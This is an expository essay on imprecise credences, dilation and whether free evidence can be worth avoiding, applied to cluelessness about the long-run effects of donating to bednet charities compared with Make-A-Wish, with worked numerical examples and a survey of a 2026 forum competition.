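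However, the permission to pay is surprisingly broad. In the coin case, Bradley and Steele's version of maximality allows a person to pay up to $0.20 to avoid looking, twice what the bet is worth. With p at 0.8, the person might later choose the worst combination, worth −$0.10, and paying $0.20 to take the bet unseen is no worse than that. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) uses a simpler extension of maximality that compares accepting and declining but not the mixed combinations, and the limit is then $0.10.

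Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences can do better, because any such rule must give up one of two standard principles. *Ordering* requires people to be able to rank any two options. *Independence* requires that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer "A if Z happens, otherwise C" to "B if Z happens, otherwise C". Γ-maximin keeps ordering and violates independence. In the coin case, a Γ-maximin chooser would rather have nothing than pay $0.40 for a bet on Y landing heads. But the bet on a match gives them that bet if X lands heads and a bet on Y landing tails otherwise, and they prefer this to having nothing if X lands heads and the same bet on tails otherwise. Strong violations of independence like this lead sophisticated choosers to pay to avoid evidence. Maximality gives up ordering instead, and lets people choose either of two options they can't rank.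 Bradley and Steele conclude that the sensible requirement is that avoiding free evidence should never be the *only* permissible choice, which is weaker than a ban on paying to avoid it.

Pedersen and Wheeler describe another rule, which they say does respect the value of free information. It begins with *E-admissibility*, under which an act is permissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the representor. It then selects among the permissible acts by maximizing expected value on the least informative function. But if a person always ends up using the same function, they choose exactly as someone with precise credences would. Pedersen and Wheeler also doubt that Good's principle is a general requirement of rationality, because it depends on strong assumptions about a person's future beliefs, preferences and choices.

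### Deferring to a better-informed self

Molinari argues that people with imprecise credences can value evidence even if they would sometimes pay to avoid it. On this proposal, valuing evidence means deferring to the person one would become by learning it. A gamble is *desirable* to someone if its expected value is positive on every function in their representor. Under a principle that Molinari calls *Strong Total Trust*, a person defers to an expert if, on the supposition that the expert finds a gamble desirable, the person finds it desirable too.

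Molinari proves that people who update by conditioning always defer to their better-informed selves in this sense, provided that every function gives each possibility positive probability. Suppose the later self would find a gamble desirable after some results and not after others. Given any result in the first group, every current function gives the gamble a positive expected value. The average of these values is also positive, so the current self finds the gamble desirable given that one of those results occurs.

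Someone can defer to their later self and still pay to keep that self from choosing. Molinari describes a sealed box that contains a default act unless the later self definitely prefers an alternative, which then replaces it. People who satisfy Strong Total Trust prefer the box to the default act whenever the two might differ. Suppose the default in the coin case is to accept the bet. The later self never definitely prefers to decline, so the box always contains an accepted bet worth $0.10. The Γ-maximin chooser pays to avoid the choice that their later self will make without a definite preference.

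The result also bears on White's reflection objection. Strong Total Trust applies only to gambles that the later self would find desirable, so unlike White's version of Reflection, it doesn't require Mark to adopt the later range for heads before the toss. Molinari shows that Mark also satisfies a stronger principle, *Identity Reflection*, which requires his credences, on the supposition that he will have a particular representor, to match that representor in full. This supports Joyce's reply that the two later belief states differ. Molinari prefers Strong Total Trust because Identity Reflection rules out deferring to experts who are unsure whether they are the expert in question.

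Molinari acknowledges that deferring is a weaker way of valuing evidence than refusing to pay to avoid it. The result is a better answer to White than to Good. People who update by conditioning defer to their later selves almost automatically, so the result is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that paying to avoid evidence is irrational.

### Mogensen's comparison of decision rules

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) needs a decision rule for people whose evidence about long-run effects is too poor to support precise credences. He argues that maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out, and his conclusion about charitable giving depends on it.

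His main complaint about Γ-maximin is that it requires people to act as if the worst expected value were correct. He argues that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't demand it. He also cites the philosopher Brian Weatherson's finding that Γ-maximin violates *Restricted Conglomerability*. This principle says that if a person will prefer one act to another whether they learn that a proposition is true or that it is false, they must already prefer that act. A Γ-maximin chooser violates it in the bet on matching coins, because they prefer accepting beforehand but will prefer declining after either result.

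Maximality has its own problem, which Mogensen illustrates with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. Adapted to coin Y, the case involves two bets offered one after the other. One wins $15 if Y lands tails and loses $10 if it lands heads, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of $5, but each has a negative expected value on some functions, so maximality permits the person to decline both. Γ-maximin, combined with planning ahead, requires them to accept both. The same problem arises with the bet on a match. Maximality permits a person who looks to decline after heads and after tails, although always accepting is worth $0.10 more than always declining on every function.

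Mogensen also considers the *liberal rule*, his name for E-admissibility. It avoids another awkward feature of maximality, which can permit an act that isn't the best on any function. Suppose X has landed heads and a person can choose a bet that pays $1 if the coins match, a bet that pays $1 if they don't, or a guaranteed $0.45. On every function, one of the two bets is worth at least $0.50, so the liberal rule forbids taking the $0.45. Maximality permits it, because neither bet is worth more than $0.45 on every function. Mogensen objects that under the liberal rule, a person's preference between two acts can depend on whether a third is available. The two rules agree whenever there are only two options.

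He also prefers maximality to Γ-maximin because of a result from Bradley and Steele. He reports that Γ-maximin can require people to pay to avoid free information where maximality only permits it. This is the closest the working paper comes to discussing dilation, which it never mentions by name.

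## Bednets, wishes and the long-run effects of giving

Mogensen's argument about charity builds on Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016). Delaying a pedestrian by even a few seconds can change who meets whom and which children they have, and those children affect others in turn. The unforeseen effects of an act therefore almost certainly outweigh the foreseen ones. They don't reliably cancel each other out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down and the average distance from the start grows in proportion to √n after n steps.

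### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves argues that much of this ignorance is harmless to people who act on expected value. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But not helping her might do the same through a parallel chain of events, and we have no reason to find either story more plausible. In such cases, which Greaves calls *simple cluelessness*, someone who gives the two stories equal credence can ignore both, because they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts.

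The argument needs some version of the principle of indifference, and the philosopher James Lenman objects that the principle is false. Without restrictions, it gives contradictory credences. The credence that a book of unknown color is red is 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the individual colors. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Medical statistics, for example, relies on some form of indifference when it uses "uninformative" prior probabilities.

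*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have some reasons to think that one act would tend to have substantially better unforeseeable consequences than another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving those children also affects the size of the population, and a larger population could be good or bad. Outside funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it is underpopulated, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are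 inconclusive.

Greaves then explores the idea that rationality requires imprecise credences in such cases. On this view, a person is clueless when the credence functions in their representor disagree about which act has the highest expected value. Greaves offers the proposal tentatively, allowing that the standard Bayesian answer, on which each person settles on precise credences and acts on them, may be correct. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can also meet the conditions for complex cluelessness, and most people make those choices without feeling paralyzed.

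### Make-A-Wish and the Against Malaria Foundation

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that AMF could save a young child's life for just under $4,500. If these were the only effects, AMF would clearly be the better choice.

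Mogensen argues that long-run effects account for almost all of the difference in expected value between funding bednets and granting wishes. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower that risk. Fewer malaria deaths might speed up innovation, strain the environment, or both. Even the effect on population is uncertain, because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. Many studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find that it offsets them only partly.

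Mogensen concludes that a rational person's representor should contain at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has higher expected value than AMF. Under the maximality rule, an impartial giver then need not prefer either charity to the other. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-run future would do better, since there is little evidence that they work.

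If the liberal rule replaces maximality, adding more charities can change whether giving to Make-A-Wish is permissible. Suppose Make-A-Wish does better than AMF on a function that assigns a high probability to harmful population growth. A family-planning charity might do better than both on that function. If on every function at least one alternative does better than Make-A-Wish, the liberal rule forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, even if the better alternative differs between functions. Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives exist, because family-planning projects could also have bad side effects.

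Mogensen admits that he cannot prove that credences must be wide enough for his argument. One obstacle is that there is no good theory of how wide they should be. White formulated a candidate, the *Chance Grounding Thesis*, on which credences should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen rejects it because of a counterexample from Joyce, who offered no replacement. A coin is drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased toward one side has a partner equally biased toward the other. The evidence leaves open a full range of chances, but the credence in each side should be exactly 0.5. Another obstacle is that people can't always tell what their own evidence is. Mogensen therefore appeals to intuition, which he considers strong and widespread enough to put the burden of proof on his opponents.

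Neither Greaves nor Mogensen mentions dilation. Their arguments don't need it, because both start from credences that are already wide, with credence functions that disagree before anyone does more research.

### A study that removes a preference

Greaves's treatment of symmetric cases rules out the most familiar source of dilation. On this view, someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed, and nothing about its bias, must have a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads. If they know this little about coin Y in the two-coin case, their credence that the coins match will be 1/2 both before and after they see coin X. Dilation therefore requires a credence that remains imprecise after any appeal to symmetry.

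Complex cluelessness can supply one, as an invented example shows. Suppose bednets either raise or lower the population, with probability 0.5 each. Independently, population growth is good in the long run with probability q, which could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The long-run effect of a donation is worth +100 if the nets move the population in the better direction and −100 if they don't. The direct benefit is +1, and doing nothing is worth 0.

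The nets move the population in the better direction with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. The long-run effects therefore have an expected value of zero, and the donation is worth +1 on every function. If researchers find that the nets raise the population, the probability that this is the better direction is q, so the donation is worth 100(2q − 1) + 1, which runs from −59 to 61. If they find that the nets lower the population, the probability is 1 − q and the range is the same. The donor can foresee that either finding will remove their preference for giving over doing nothing.

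This result depends heavily on the initial probability of 0.5. If the nets raise the population with probability r, a donation is worth 1 + 100(2r − 1)(2q − 1) before any research.

| What the donor has learned | Value of giving if r = 0.5 | Value of giving if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −11 to 13 |
| The effect on population | −59 to 61 | −59 to 61 |
| Whether growth is good | 1 | 21 or −19 |
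| Both | 101 or −99 | 101 or −99 |

With r at 0.6, the study still dilates the probability that the nets move the population in the better direction, from [0.44, 0.56] to [0.2, 0.8]. But the donor had no preference between giving and doing nothing before the study, so the dilation doesn't remove one. Giving is better than doing nothing on every function at the start only if r lies between about 0.492 and 0.508. It's hard to see what could justify such precision, since both Greaves and Mogensen treat the effect on population as a complex question. Credences of exactly 0.5 are available in cases of simple cluelessness, such as whether delaying a pedestrian will lead to one more birth or one fewer, but nobody can study effects like that.

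A Γ-maximin donor who starts with r at 0.5 would sacrifice almost 1 unit of value to avoid the population study. Maximality permits this but never requires it. The difficulty arises because the study answers only one of the two questions. If the donor can learn both answers for free and then give only if the nets do good, they have a 0.5 chance of gaining 101. That is worth 50.5 on every function, far more than giving immediately. The donor could also avoid dilation by first finding out whether growth is good, which leaves the value of giving at 1, but that is probably the harder question to answer.

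DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, warns against partial research for a different reason. In his example, someone can't tell whether a campaign to pause AI development would do more good than harm, so they study the parts of the problem they can make progress on. He argues that if the answer still depends on the other parts, they will be no better able to judge the campaign afterward. This is not dilation, because the person had no settled judgment to begin with.

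### Belief inertia

Sometimes evidence accumulates without narrowing a wide range of credences. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis presents this problem, called *belief inertia*, as a serious drawback of imprecise credences. In the usual example, a person knows nothing about a coin's bias, and their range for heads runs from 0 to 1. The coin then lands heads in 90 of 100 tosses. A credence function that started out as if it already reflected 1 head and 9,900 tails now gives heads a probability of about 0.009. One that started out with those numbers reversed gives it about 0.999. Both have moved toward the observed frequency, but the representor can contain functions that are arbitrarily resistant to evidence, so the overall range doesn't shrink.

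Dilation, by contrast, can happen after a single observation, and it requires a range that can still widen. Both problems could affect the bednet donor. The population study would widen the range of values for giving, and inertia about q could then keep it wide.

Lewis applies the problem to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). Suppose someone is deeply unsure whether AMF's work increases population growth, and their representor includes functions that give this claim probabilities above and below 0.5. Several studies and a systematic review then all find that it does. Since studies can be wrong, the representor could reasonably have included a function that stays below 0.5 even after this evidence. If enough of the long-run value depends on this question, the person will never be able to say whether giving to AMF is better than doing nothing. They could avoid this by excluding functions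 that are too resistant to the expected evidence, but Lewis considers that ad hoc.

In a footnote, Lewis describes another way for ranges to widen. If a person has imprecise credences in A and in B given A, the range of possible values for an act grows as they add links to the chain. This is not dilation, because the widening comes from extending the analysis rather than from learning a result.

### Precise but fragile credences

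Lewis recommends that people use precise credences and keep track of how fragile they are. A credence is fragile if its holder expects further thought to change it. In simple cluelessness, people are resiliently uncertain, since no amount of thought would help them choose which way to move their hands to prevent hurricanes. In complex cluelessness, their credences are fragile, and they may be able to improve them. Lewis concludes that altruists should spend more effort on questions such as whether economic growth is good in the long run, which are harder to answer than how many deaths bednets prevent but matter far more.

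Precise credences would also make the population study worth having. With q at 0.55, the expected value of giving is 1 before the study, 11 if the study shows that the nets raise the population, and −9 if it shows that they lower it. A donor who waits for the result and gives only if the nets raise the population can expect a gain of 5.5.

Lewis supports his view with evidence from forecasting. In December 2017, he gave a 10% probability that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. None did, so his forecast received a Brier score of 0.02. Lower scores are better, and because the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", always answering 50% would score 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, against about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions, despite knowing very little about many of the topics. He argues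 that a person with very wide credences would have had no view on bets that forecasters can reliably win. If quick guesses beat chance in politics, they should also beat it slightly on long-run effects, and even a slight advantage is enough to favor AMF over Make-A-Wish.

DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise forecast isn't the same as a precise one chosen at random. He grants that precision captures useful information in geopolitics, but sees no clear way to tell how far this holds for the distant future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions declined toward chance by five years out. Altruistic decisions may also depend on small differences in probability and on many variables at once. In the bednet example, once researchers have found that the nets raise the population, giving is worthwhile if q is above 0.495 and harmful if it is below. Lewis needs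 only a better-than-even chance of choosing the correct side, but no one has ever been able to score guesses about such questions.

DiGiovanni argues for imprecision because a single best guess can be arbitrary. When considerations conflict and nothing determines how to weigh them, the evidence doesn't favor one weighting, and a set of probability functions reflects that. Averaging the functions would require a second set of weights, which could be just as arbitrary. He accepts that the set's boundaries are partly arbitrary too, but thinks they are less so than a precise number. If maximality permits several acts, a person can choose among them for other reasons, such as a duty to address ongoing moral atrocities, so a donor who loses an impartial preference for giving may still have reason to give.

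Dilation comes up in DiGiovanni's essay only in a footnote on alternative updating rules, which cites Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* (2014). That paper examines whether people can avoid or mitigate dilation by changing how they update, or by using only sets of probabilities that prevent it.

### Dilation in the cluelessness competition

In 2026 the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's work on cluelessness. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) summarized his argument for entrants. The argument relies on *unawareness*, the idea that people understand long-run consequences too coarsely to compare acts impartially. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported 76 entries in *Results*. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton, and the winning essays did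 not significantly change their minds.

A commenter, K. Kirdan, mentioned dilation by name in Tremlett's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a discussion thread that accompanied the competition. Kirdan was defending learning, and found it strange that trying to become less clueless should be no better justified than acting at random. Kirdan acknowledged that some people with imprecise credences may have to pay to avoid free knowledge, and that with dilation, "new information may make your intervals wider than before", but considered it more important that knowledge isn't really free. Kirdan doesn't claim that evidence about long-run effects causes dilation, and doesn't mention that dilation requires every possible result to widen the range.

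In the same thread, the philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected another of Kirdan's comments, pointing out that overlapping ranges don't determine what maximality permits. Suppose a second bednet charity has the same long-run effects as the first but a direct benefit of +2. After the population study, the first is worth between −59 and 61 and the second between −58 and 62. The second is still better by 1 on every function, so the donor still prefers it to the first, even though dilation has removed their preference for giving over doing nothing.

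Magnus Vinding's essay, one of two that shared second place, argued for degrees of preference instead of the all-or-nothing verdicts of maximality. Aldred and Tremlett include Clifton's description of one possible measure, which divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. After the population study, the midpoint for giving is still 1 and the half-width is 60, so the donor would still have a very weak preference of 1/60 for giving. Vinding also recommended research to refine such estimates. Clifton objected that the boundaries of people's representors are too fuzzy for even these comparisons. The bednet example supports his objection, because if q can be at most 0.79 instead of 0.8, and the nets turn out to raise the population, the midpoint falls to 0 and the preference disappears.

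*The Learning Trap* (2026), an entry by the AI model Claude Fable 5, argued that exploring can be better than abstaining on every function in a representor. In one of its models, a person can stick with a familiar activity worth 1 per period or try an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new activity is worth 2 per period. Otherwise, the person loses 50 once and returns to the familiar one. Over 500 periods, trying the new activity is better whenever p is above about 0.09, so maximality requires trying it if the person's range for p is 0.15 to 0.9.

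In a reply to *The Learning Trap*, DiGiovanni objected that the number of periods is itself unknown. He also argued that discovering some new considerations isn't enough, because people would need to discover every one that determines whether an act does more good than harm. The model has only one unknown, which a single trial resolves, so dilation cannot occur. The bednet donor faces two unknowns and loses their preference when they resolve only the first.
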